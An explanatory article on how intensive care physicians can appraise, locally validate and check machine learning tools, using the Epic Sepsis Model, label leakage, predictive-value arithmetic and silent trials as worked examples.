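# Training intensive care physicians to check machine learning tools and recognise their errors

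## What these tools do in intensive care and what physicians are asked to check

An intensive care unit (ICU) continuously monitors and treats patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail, often using machines that take over breathing or kidney function. Intensivists are the physicians who specialise in this work. ICUs increasingly use software that estimates a patient's risk of deterioration, reads scans, proposes treatments or summarises the record. Much of this software relies on machine learning, in which a program derives rules from the records of past patients instead of developers writing them by hand. A tool's output is what it shows the clinician, such as a score, an alert, a dose or a paragraph of text. Outputs are sometimes wrong, and hospitals rely on physicians to notice the errors.

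A nurse whom Barry, Purdue and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* gave a very plain example: someone brushes their teeth, and the heart monitor alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm from the lower chambers of the heart that can be fatal. The movement disturbs the electrical trace (the ECG), and the disturbance looks like the arrhythmia. Anyone at the bedside can see that the patient is awake and holding a toothbrush. From a screen down the corridor the check takes a little more work. The alarm study *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* illustrates it with a true episode, in which the other ECG leads agreed and the arterial pressure trace fell to near zero. (Some patients keep a pulse through real ventricular tachycardia, so a healthy pressure is good evidence of a false alarm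 but not proof.)

Skipping the check can lead staff to respond to an emergency that isn't there. *Tremor Artifact Presenting as Pseudo-Ventricular Tachycardia* (Ul Haiy, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes a 47-year-old hospital patient whose tremor led staff to call an emergency team, although she had no symptoms and a pulse of 93. A full ECG then showed a normal rhythm. False alarms also wear people down. Michele Pelter, a professor at the UCSF School of Nursing, says that as many as 90% of monitor alarms are false and warns that nurses can miss the true ones as a result.

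A rhythm alarm may not use machine learning, but it raises the same problem. Software has turned noisy signals into a claim about a patient, and someone has to decide whether to believe it. The answer arrives within seconds in the toothbrush example, but it may take days or never come for a prediction of sepsis, the life-threatening organ failure that can follow an infection.

### The main kinds of tool

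Risk prediction is the most common use of these tools. In *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, Freyer, Buch and colleagues (2026) found 36 AI devices intended for ICUs on the US and EU markets, 13 of which make predictions. The CLEWICU System, for instance, estimates how likely an adult patient is to become haemodynamically unstable, meaning that blood pressure and flow are no longer adequate. Some of these tools only show a number, while others raise an alert when the number passes a limit.

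Tools that analyse images are less common in intensive care than elsewhere in medicine. Nine of the 36 devices do so, compared with about 84% of all AI devices that the US regulator has authorised. One, sold in both markets, examines chest X-rays to help staff judge whether a breathing tube is in the right place. A physician can check its output by looking at the same X-ray to see where the tube ends, but cannot yet compare a forecast of tomorrow's blood pressure with a measurement.

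Other tools recommend treatment. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, describe one from a trial called PRECISE. Its algorithm picks out patients with infection who may be more likely to survive if they receive a balanced salt solution instead of ordinary saline, and a prompt then invites the clinician to change the order. Closed-loop ventilators go a step further and adjust their own settings, so that the physician reviews a change already in force. (Clinicians tend to count these ventilators as AI, though some follow fixed physiological rules.)

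Large language models (LLMs), which produce text, are the newest of these tools. Physicians use them to suggest diagnoses and to draft or summarise notes. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic critical care physicians in China for *The "DeepSeek effect" and the adoption–integration gap of generative artificial intelligence*, and more than 80% agreed that such models are useful for suggesting differential diagnoses (the conditions that could explain a patient's signs) and for documentation. LLMs make different kinds of mistakes from risk scores. For example, a summary can be wrong because it leaves out a sentence, and nothing on the screen shows the omission.

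### How widely ICUs use them

A device can be on the market but hardly used. The staff Barry and colleagues interviewed had a sepsis tool in their record system and rarely looked at it. The research literature also suggests very little use. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,263 studies and found that only 25 (2%) had put a model into a clinical environment. None of the 25 involved an LLM. Freyer and colleagues object that studies are a poor guide to practice, since a manufacturer can sell a device without publishing a paper on it, and many published models never had a route to market. That seems right, and the review's search also ended in June 2024, which is a long time ago for LLMs.

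Surveys give a closer view of daily work, although people who answer surveys about AI are probably keener on it than their colleagues. *Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals* (Theilen, Kramer and colleagues, 2026) reports 510 responses, mostly from Europe. Some 37% of respondents regularly encountered AI at work. Closed-loop ventilation was the most familiar form, which 68% had come across, compared with 13% for decision support systems. Only two people mentioned generative AI, but the responses date from 2023. In early 2025, Darla and colleagues surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Of these, 22 had used AI in practice, and 16 used it at least weekly.

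In China, Zhou and colleagues surveyed one group of physicians in December 2024 and another a year later, after the release of the DeepSeek models. The share using generative AI rose from 64.7% to 94.1%, while the share with any formal training in it was almost unchanged, at 13.2% and 13.7%. The true rates may be lower, because the surveys recruited through conferences and professional chat groups. They also counted physicians as users whether they asked a chatbot about the literature or about a patient. Even so, the output that an intensivist sees most often may now come from a general chatbot, for which the hospital has no test results, rather than from a cleared device.

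### How a model is made

A company building a sepsis alert starts with vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and notes from past patients. Of the studies that built a model in the review by Berkhout and colleagues, 46% used a version of MIMIC, a public database. These studies therefore draw on the patients and practices of one hospital, because MIMIC comes from a single centre, and its latest version stops in 2019 (Hadweh, Niset and colleagues, 2025, *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*). The measurements can also be inaccurate. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, are less accurate in people with darker skin, and a model cannot correct for this unless its developers account for it.

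The label is the answer that the model has to predict, in this case "developed sepsis" as the developers define it in their data. Records contain no direct measurement of sepsis, so developers build the label from indirect evidence such as billing codes or blood cultures. In *Use of artificial intelligence in critical care*, Pinsky, Bedoya and colleagues (2024) describe such labels as proxies for the real outcome and note that some definitions rely on information that is unavailable in real time. A related fault is label leakage, in which the inputs contain traces of the answer. If the inputs include antibiotic orders, the model can "predict" sepsis that a physician already suspects, and its accuracy on old records will then make it look better than it is.

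Fitting is the step in which a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions come as close to the labels as it can get them. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, each input x has a weight w, and the predicted risk is

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

where b sets the baseline. Fitting means finding values of b and w that give high risks to past patients with the label and low risks to those without it. Larger models have vastly more weights and no formula that a person could read, but the principle is the same. For LLMs the main exercise is predicting the next word across huge collections of text, so nothing in the procedure guarantees that a fluent summary agrees with the chart.

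A tool issues an alert when a patient's estimated risk crosses a threshold that someone has chosen. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the tool leaves unflagged. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. When an alert appears, a physician most wants to know the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, which also depends heavily on how common the condition is. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. If 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, it flags 80 of them and 180 of the other 900, for a PPV of 31%. If only 20 of the 1,000 have sepsis, the same tool flags 16 of them and 196 others, and the PPV drops to under 8%. Hadweh and colleagues cite an independent test of the widely deployed Epic Sepsis Model that found a sensitivity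 of 33% and a PPV of 12%, meaning that it missed two thirds of septic patients and that about seven in eight of its alerts were false.

In the last step, the tool displays its prediction. It could show a risk of 30% as a number alone, a red banner or a curve beside the readings behind it, and some of these make checking easier than others. Tools that show the number need to be well calibrated, meaning that predicted risks match how often events occur. For example, about 30 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30% should go on to have the event.

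A tool's performance can change once it is in use. One cause is dataset shift, a difference between the data developers used to build a model and the data it now receives. *On the Purpose of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*, by Drudi, Matta and colleagues, gives the example of a kidney injury model built before balanced salt solutions became widespread, which might overestimate risk in a hospital that has since moved away from saline. One remedy is recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks to match observed rates and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Retraining fits the model again on new data, which takes more work.

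### What "validate" can mean

"Validation" refers to three jobs. Researchers validate a model in a journal article, a hospital validates it before going live, and a physician is supposed to validate each alert. These jobs require different evidence and skills, and doing one well is little indication that the others will be done well. The term usually excludes a fourth job, reporting errors.

| Job | What the physician examines | When | What it leaves open |
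|---|---|---|---|
| Appraising the tool | Published studies and the developer's documents | Before the unit adopts it | Whether it works on this unit's patients |
| Testing it locally | Outputs and outcomes for the unit's own patients | Before launch, then at intervals | Whether today's output is right for this patient |
| Judging one output | The output against the patient | Whenever it could change care | Whether the tool is any good in general |
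| Reporting errors | A wrong output and its circumstances | Soon after the event | Whether the error is part of a pattern, until others report too |

Appraising a tool includes checking for external validation, which is a test on patients from places or periods that the developers did not use to build the model. Berkhout and colleagues found external validation in 24% of studies. Regulatory clearance does not replace it. Of the 27 US devices that Freyer and colleagues list, 24 reached the market by showing substantial equivalence to an earlier device, and in a few cases the earlier device was for a different condition or type of image.

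Local validation means testing the model on the patients of the unit that will use it. The safest way to begin is a silent run, a trial period in which the hospital records the tool's outputs without showing them to clinicians. Pinsky and colleagues explain that testing on old records cannot fully replace this, because live data often differ in quality and in what is available at a given moment.

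Group statistics are of limited help at the bedside. A physician who knows that the PPV is 31% knows that roughly seven in ten alerts are false, but still has to judge whether the current alert is one of them. Two rates measure how well physicians do this. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that a physician rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that they reject. Both are needed because a physician who rejects every output has a perfect detection rate but gets no benefit from the tool. The opposite error is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. Experiments can measure this bias by showing physicians deliberately wrong outputs. Clinicians worry about it, and 81% of respondents in the survey by Theilen and colleagues feared that people would come to accept AI recommendations without reflection.

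A physician who rejects a wrong output protects that patient, but the tool will make the same error with the next one unless somebody reports it to the people who maintain the tool. They can recalibrate or retrain it only if the report contains enough information.

*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* (Cecconi and colleagues, 2025), a consensus of 22 experts, is the fullest professional statement on these duties in critical care. Its recommendations cover ethical and human-centred use, clinician training, shared data standards, and governance. The experts want medical schools to teach data science and the limits of AI in the core curriculum, experienced staff to be trained too, and incident reporting to be built into clinical software. Not everyone will agree with their view that physicians should not insist on a full explanation of how a model reached its result.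 They want training to teach physicians to ask instead whether the output is plausible, agrees with known biology and fits established clinical reasoning.

This is expert opinion. Four chairs chose the panel for its contributions to the field, and the group worked by discussion, without voting or grading evidence. The plausibility test can also fail when the physician and the tool miss the same diagnosis. In the panel's own example, a sepsis tool misses an unusual presentation or a tropical infection because its training data contained too few such cases, and the clinician, reassured, delays the antibiotic. The low score looks plausible to a physician who has not thought of the infection either. If physicians believed a tool only when it agreed with them, it would add nothing to their judgement.

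### Why intensive care is a hard place to check

Darla and colleagues found that 75% of their respondents would trust AI for stable patients on a general ward, compared with 44% for critically ill patients in the ICU. The sample was small and the cases were hypothetical, but the respondents' greater caution about ICU patients is reasonable.

A physician making a decision about a patient in shock may have only minutes, while other patients' alarms continue. A single bed can also produce ECG, pressure and ventilator traces all day, with movement artefacts in them. Laboratory values arrive hours apart and staff may enter observations late, so a score that looks current may be based partly on old data.

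Treatment also changes the signals that both the tool and the physician use. Vasopressors, drugs that tighten blood vessels, can keep blood pressure normal while the circulation fails. A ventilator may set the breathing rate, and dialysis lowers creatinine, the blood marker physicians use to track kidney function. A reassuring monitor reading may not confirm a reassuring score, because the same drug may have produced both. Treatment can also make a correct warning look like an error. If a tool predicts a fall in blood pressure and the team prevents it, the warning may be recorded as a false alarm in a later audit.

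Drudi and colleagues stress that diagnoses such as sepsis and pneumonia are human interpretations, and that experts reading the same material disagree. A fast heart rate may point to infection or to the body compensating for lost fluid, and the patient often receives both antibiotics and fluids before anyone can tell which. Even if the patient recovers, it is unclear which treatment was needed. An instructor may therefore have no correct answer against which to mark a trainee's response to an alert in such a case.

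## Checking how an algorithm was built

A developer who builds a sepsis alert faces the same difficulty as the instructor, but with thousands of patients, because someone has to decide which past patients had sepsis and when it began. That decision and a few others largely determine what the tool can do. Physicians can ask about these decisions before the tool reaches their unit, and they can understand the answers without knowing how to program. The Epic Sepsis Model is a good teaching example because outside researchers have examined it repeatedly and can explain much of what went wrong with its first version.

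### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. Its sepsis model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, updates it several times an hour, and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. In its documents, Epic reports an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

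*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. A stay counted as septic if it met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code together with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. By that definition, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis, and the AUROC was 0.63.

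At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, nearly one in five. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, which gives the PPV of 12% mentioned earlier. The model missed the other 1,709 septic stays. Patients received timely antibiotics in all but 183 of the 843 stays, so the alert added little.

Epic disputed the choice of threshold. A company representative told Fierce Healthcare that a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team casting a wide net, and that a higher one would produce fewer false positives (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). A higher threshold would have reduced false positives, but it would also have missed even more cases. It would not have changed the AUROC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

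Most of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures seems to come from how Epic labelled sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, although billing habits differ between hospitals and services. It also set the onset as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Singh objects that a model built on this label predicts when clinicians will recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

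### How label leakage works

Using antibiotics as a predictor in the first version made matters worse. Suppose a physician sees a feverish, confused patient at 10:00 and suspects sepsis. She orders blood cultures and a lactate (a blood marker that rises when tissues are short of oxygen), and at 10:20 she orders an antibiotic. When the model next runs at 10:30, its inputs include the antibiotic order. Such orders were common among the septic patients in its training data and rare among the others, so the order pushes the score over the threshold and sets off an alert.

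Suppose a sepsis model's score depends partly on the orders physicians place when they suspect sepsis. A physician concludes at 10:00 that a patient has sepsis, the model alerts at 10:30, and the patient meets the formal criteria at noon, when the last laboratory results arrive. An evaluation that compares the alert time with noon credits the model with correctly predicting sepsis an hour and a half in advance, even though the physician recognised it before the model did. If nobody suspects sepsis, those orders are missing, and the score may stay low when a warning would be most useful.

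One way to test for leakage is to discard every score produced after clinicians acted and measure how well the rest perform. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues did this for the first version in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), using 77,582 stays at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They took the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, lactate or blood cultures as the sign that a clinician had recognised the problem.

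| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance before anyone had acted. In 85% of septic stays, an order came before the patient met the criteria.

Leakage is probably only part of the explanation. Early in a stay the record contains less information, so any model would do worse. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. When they made the same cut, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. On a rough reading, scarce data would explain more than half of the Epic model's drop and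 leakage the rest.

In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review), Epic replied that organisations using the model in other workflows had published evidence of better patient outcomes. An alert that only repeats what staff already suspect might still improve outcomes by prompting them to act sooner. But a hospital that wants to find overlooked cases needs a tool that works before the first order.

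### What evaluations of the second version found

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model. It adds up the results of many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated its live scores in 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. They report that 95 organisations were using the second version in August 2025 and more than 100 still used the original.

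The new version is clearly better, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the new version's AUROC was only slightly lower, at 0.80 to 0.90.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reported a less reassuring result from a silent run covering 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the Boston area. Under Sepsis-3, the most common definition in research, removing the scores that followed a culture or antibiotic order made no difference, but removing those that followed a lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. The two studies rescored the model in slightly different ways, so their results may not conflict, but a hospital would be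 wise to repeat the test on its own data.

Most alerts are still false. At thresholds that caught 60% of septic patients, the PPV in the four systems was 13% to 26%. The threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital cannot safely copy another hospital's threshold.

The headline figures also overstate performance in the ICU. About two thirds of the encounters that Dutta and colleagues studied were emergency visits that ended without admission, and a score can fairly easily rank a patient with a sprained ankle below one in shock. When they tested whether each score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in the ICU.

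A model's measured performance also depends on how its scores are counted. Many evaluations use one score per stay, usually the highest, but clinicians receive alerts one at a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods on 31,951 stays in another Boston-area system, which had not retrained the model locally. With one score per stay, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%. With hourly scores, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or about 24 false alerts for every true one.

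They say this is because the per-stay method ignores false alerts that a septic patient set off more than eight hours before onset. It also benefits from the short stays of the other patients, half of whom left within about five hours and had little time to trigger a false alert. The hourly method's results depend on the time window the researchers choose, but it is closer to what a physician on a night shift would experience.

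### Eight questions for a paper or a vendor's file

A trainee can use the following questions to assess a journal article or a vendor's documents. The order matters because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. What decision should the output change, for which patients, and who acts on it? A good answer fits in a sentence, such as "prompts the ward nurse to assess an adult inpatient for sepsis within an hour". "Supports clinical decision-making" is a bad answer, and it predicts alerts that go to people who can do nothing with them, or a ward tool that ends up in use on ventilated patients. If the vendor stays vague, the unit can write the sentence itself and ask the vendor to confirm it in writing.

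2. Who were the training patients? The file should name the type of hospital and unit, the dates, and the number of patients who had the outcome. A large total is no substitute. Drudi and colleagues give the example of a model for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, whose developers trained it only at a referral centre. It may do badly in a community ICU where more of the patients have had surgery or trauma. The first Epic model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A vendor that will not describe its patients in full can still say what share of them were in an ICU. Without that figure, it is safest to assume there were few.

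3. How did the developers define the label, and what time did they give it? They should state a definition that clinicians would accept, give the rule for the time of onset, and say whether anyone checked a sample of charts. Without this information, two AUROCs are not comparable. The model that Dutta and colleagues tested scored 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 on the same patients, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Timing matters just as much at the bedside. For *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts of real cases, and on average they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. An alert two hours "early" by that label could be five hours late by theirs. If the vendor will not give its definition, the unit can ask for the labels of some of its own past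 patients and have two intensivists compare them with the charts.

4. What are the inputs, and could any of them contain the answer? The best reply is a full list, with the time at which each item becomes available to the live system, and a result rescored on data from before treatment. Orders, specialist consultations and transfers deserve suspicion because they record what a clinician already thought. Images can leak as well: Drudi and colleagues describe a pneumonia model that relied on signs of a portable X-ray machine, which staff use for sicker patients. Treatments among the inputs do not rule a tool out. The developers of the model in *Machine learning prediction of sepsis in paralytic ileus using interpretable clinical models* included some as markers of severity and said so, which tells the reader what to test. The sign of leakage on the unit is an alert that tends to arrive just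 after the physician's own orders. When the vendor will not list the inputs, comparing alert times with order times in a silent run can reveal the same thing.

5. How does the tool handle missing values? Values are rarely missing by chance, since staff may not have measured lactate because the patient looked well. The developers should say how much was missing and what the model does about it. In the Mass General Brigham version, a blank oxygen field counts as room air. That is sensible for most emergency visits, but it could be badly wrong for a ventilated patient whose settings have not reached the record. The second Epic model also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and at Michigan this left out 30% of septic encounters. A low score may therefore only mean that the tool has little to work with. If the vendor does not explain, physicians should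 give low scores no weight in newly admitted patients with few results.

6. How did the developers split the data? No patient should appear in both the training set and the test set, and ideally the test patients come from a later period. Dutta and colleagues trained their version on patients from early 2023 and tested it on others from 2024. If developers instead shuffle individual readings, one patient's Monday may be in the training set and the same patient's Tuesday in the test set. The model can then do well by recognising the patient, an advantage it loses with new admissions. Where the vendor gives no details, the reader should disregard the developer's own test results and go to the next question.

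7. Who has tested the tool elsewhere, and on which version? Independent researchers using live data from several hospitals, with separate ICU results, would be ideal. "Validated" may only mean that the developers held back some of their own patients. A study of the old version says little about the new one, and a locally retrained model is in effect a new model. If nobody outside the company has tested the tool, the hospital should expect its performance to fall and has only its own local validation to rely on.

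8. Do the results include calibration and subgroups? The file should include a calibration plot, because a score that looks like a percentage may not be one. With the Epic model, a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Overall accuracy can hide failures in particular groups, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the gap between AI and traditional teaching methods in medical education*, call the "accuracy paradox". In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, the model wrongly flagged about a third of patients over 69 who did not have sepsis, and missed about two thirds of septic patients under 34 (there were only 54 of these). If the vendor has no calibration results, physicians should use the score only to rank patients. If it has no subgroup results, they should not assume that the average applies to the patient in front of them.

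### TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI

Two published checklists cover the same ground in more detail. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists what researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model. Its 27 items, divided into 52 parts, came from two survey rounds and a consensus meeting. A paper can meet every item by honestly describing a poor method, and Collins and colleagues warn against using the checklist to judge quality.

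PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is the tool for checking how an algorithm was built. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, grouped into four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. Users also judge whether the study applies to their own patients and purpose. A single "no" or "probably no" puts the whole domain at high risk of bias, according to *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*.

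Poor reporting limits the usefulness of either checklist. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older PROBAST because many of the papers it reviewed left out details such as calibration or safeguards against leakage, so a full PROBAST+AI rating would mostly have recorded missing information.

Few clinicians will work through 34 questions between ward rounds. The table shows where to find the answers to the eight above.

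| Question | TRIPOD+AI items | Closest PROBAST+AI domain |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | 3b | Judgement of applicability |
| Training patients | 5a, 6b | Participants and data sources |
| Label and its timing | 8a | Outcome |
| Inputs and leakage | 6c, 9b | Predictors |
| Missing values | 11 | Analysis |
| Data split | 12a | Analysis |
| External testing | 16, 20c | Participants and data sources |
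| Calibration and subgroups | 12e, 23a | Analysis |

A physician with ten minutes should read items 8a and 9b, which cover the outcome and the predictors. A statistician can judge the sample size and model fitting better than most intensivists can, but it takes someone who has treated sepsis to see that a doctor who orders a lactate test often suspects sepsis already.

### What developers must tell hospitals

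In the United States, the most detailed disclosure requirements come from the rules for certified health record software. The federal rule HTI-1, which the health department finalised in December 2023, required developers of this software to give users 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supplied, starting in January 2025. The items included the intended use, the inputs, how well the training data represented the intended patients, any external testing, and measures of accuracy and fairness. The rule had two large gaps. It did not cover companies that sold separate tools directly to hospitals, and it allowed developers to mark external testing as unavailable.

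In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements, so a hospital should check the current text before citing the rule to a vendor. For devices cleared through the usual route, the US regulator also publishes a summary with the intended use and some account of the testing, though it may not cover labels or missing data.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires a device's instructions to state its purpose, intended patients and users, performance and remaining risks. It does not specifically require the manufacturer to explain to a hospital how it labelled or split its training data. The AI Act of 2024 goes further by requiring instructions for high-risk systems to cover accuracy and, where appropriate, performance in particular groups and information about the training and test data. However, the Act as adopted applies these duties to AI in medical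 devices only from August 2027, so European hospitals cannot yet rely on them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

For now, a hospital has the most leverage before it signs the contract, when it can make answers to the eight questions a condition of purchase. Pinsky and colleagues describe vendors' openness as inconsistent, and recommend a model card, a short document with the key facts about a model. Sometimes the hospital already has access to the information. Epic said in 2021 that its customers' administrators could see the sepsis model's full formula and inputs, and that its customer website had accuracy figures and details of the model's training. An intensivist who wants to know whether antibiotic orders raise the score should ask the hospital's informatics team first.

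## Testing the tool on your own unit's patients

The vendor's answers, however complete, describe how the tool performed on other hospitals' patients, so the unit still needs a local validation. Most of the work is clinical judgement and counting, which an intensivist can do, but parts need a statistician or the hospital's IT staff. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) propose in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* that hospitals set up permanent units for this kind of quality control, in which clinicians work closely with statisticians, IT staff and the model's developers.

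| Step | The intensivist's part | What needs a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Question and threshold | Decides what an alert should lead to and how many false alarms are acceptable | Statistician calculates how many patients the test needs |
| Silent run | Compares a few scores with the bedside data | IT staff connect the tool and store its outputs |
| True answer | Writes the definition and reads the charts | Statistician draws the sample of charts |
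| Two-by-two table | Counts and divides | Statistician adds the margins of error |
| Calibration | Compares expected with observed events | Statistician draws the calibration plot |
| Subgroups | Chooses the groups before the run | Statistician judges whether a difference could be chance |
| Alerts per shift | Counts them | IT staff simulate different rules for muting repeats |
| Decision | Decides with the nurses and managers concerned | Statistician calculates net benefit across several thresholds |

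Consider an adult ICU that admits 1,000 patients a year and is thinking of buying a sepsis tool. Six hours after each admission, the tool calculates the patient's risk of developing sepsis over the next two days. (Most real tools recalculate the risk all day, which complicates the counting.)

### The question and the threshold

The unit starts by writing down what staff should do in response to an alert. In this case, a physician will examine the patient and decide whether to take cultures. If the intensivists agree to examine up to ten patients to find one who is developing sepsis, they should act when the predicted risk is 10% or higher. If the alert led straight to a broad-spectrum antibiotic, a false alarm would do more harm, so they would want a higher threshold.

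Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, insist that the threshold should be chosen on medical grounds. Picking the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, a common statistical shortcut, assumes that the two are equally important, which is almost never true in medicine. Clinicians can reasonably disagree about the right threshold. For a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%. The unit should agree on a threshold before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it is tempting to choose the one that makes the tool look best. For the same reason, it should write down in advance what result would lead it to refuse the tool.

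### The silent run

The unit next runs the tool silently, with its alerts hidden from clinicians, because seeing alerts changes what clinicians do. The four health systems that tested the second Epic model had already switched it on, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that its alerts may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that counted towards their definition of sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate than it was.

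A silent run can also uncover faults that have nothing to do with medicine. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on images held back from the original dataset. On new patients it fell to 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney. Adjusting for the new patients' ages and the side of the affected kidney, which the team suspected had caused the drop, barely helped. Most of the problem came from the file format, because the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to about 0.85.

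*P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-day silent run in early 2026 at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, in a paediatric ICU of about 100 beds. Every 30 minutes, the model calculated each patient's risk of a critical event, meaning a cardiac arrest that needed resuscitation, an unplanned intubation, a dose of dilute adrenaline, or connection to a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. The team had set the alert threshold beforehand at the level that caught 80% of events in records from 2021 and 2022.

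The analysis covered 1,005 patients and 99 events. The model warned of 73% of the events between 1 and 24 hours ahead. The shortfall from 80% could be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from 64% to 81%. An older rule-based tool caught 39%, and staff caught 23% in their huddles, where they name the patients they are most worried about. The huddles are only a rough measure of human judgement, because they took place twice a day while the model ran 48 times a day.

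Requests to the record system sometimes failed during the run, and the model then used the latest data it had stored, if any. Tweedy and colleagues want this fixed before clinicians see the scores. A physician using such a tool would also need to know how old the data behind each score were.

### Finding out who really had the condition

To count hits and misses, the team needs to know whether each patient actually had the condition or event the tool predicts. In Philadelphia this was fairly easy, because registries and drug records show whether a child was resuscitated or intubated. Deciding whether a patient had sepsis takes more judgement. An automated definition can sort thousands of records, but Wong and colleagues note that its results only imperfectly match the judgements of physicians who read the charts. Their definition required cultures and antibiotics, so it left out untreated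 septic patients, who most need an alert.

Blinded chart review avoids this problem. Two intensivists read each chart separately, apply a definition they wrote in advance, and record whether the patient developed sepsis and when. A third settles any disagreement. None of them sees the tool's score, because a reviewer who knows there was an alert will look harder for sepsis.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 trials. Nearly all reported measures such as AUROC and PPV, but far fewer described checking the tool's outputs against what clinicians found. The review also found no formal guidelines for running a silent trial. An international project called CANAIRI is now writing some, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

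### The two-by-two table

After a year, the reviewers in the example unit have found sepsis in 100 of the 1,000 patients. They can now sort the patients by whether the tool gave an alert and whether the reviewers found sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 135 | 215 |
| No alert | 20 | 765 | 785 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The sensitivity is 80%, the specificity 85% and the PPV 37% (80 of 215 alerts).

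Now suppose the hospital's cardiac surgery unit wants the same tool, but only 3% of its patients develop sepsis. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the tool will flag 24 of the 30 septic patients in every 1,000, and about 146 of the 970 without sepsis. The PPV falls to about 14%. Physicians who learned to trust the tool's alerts in the first unit would be wrong to trust them as much in the second.

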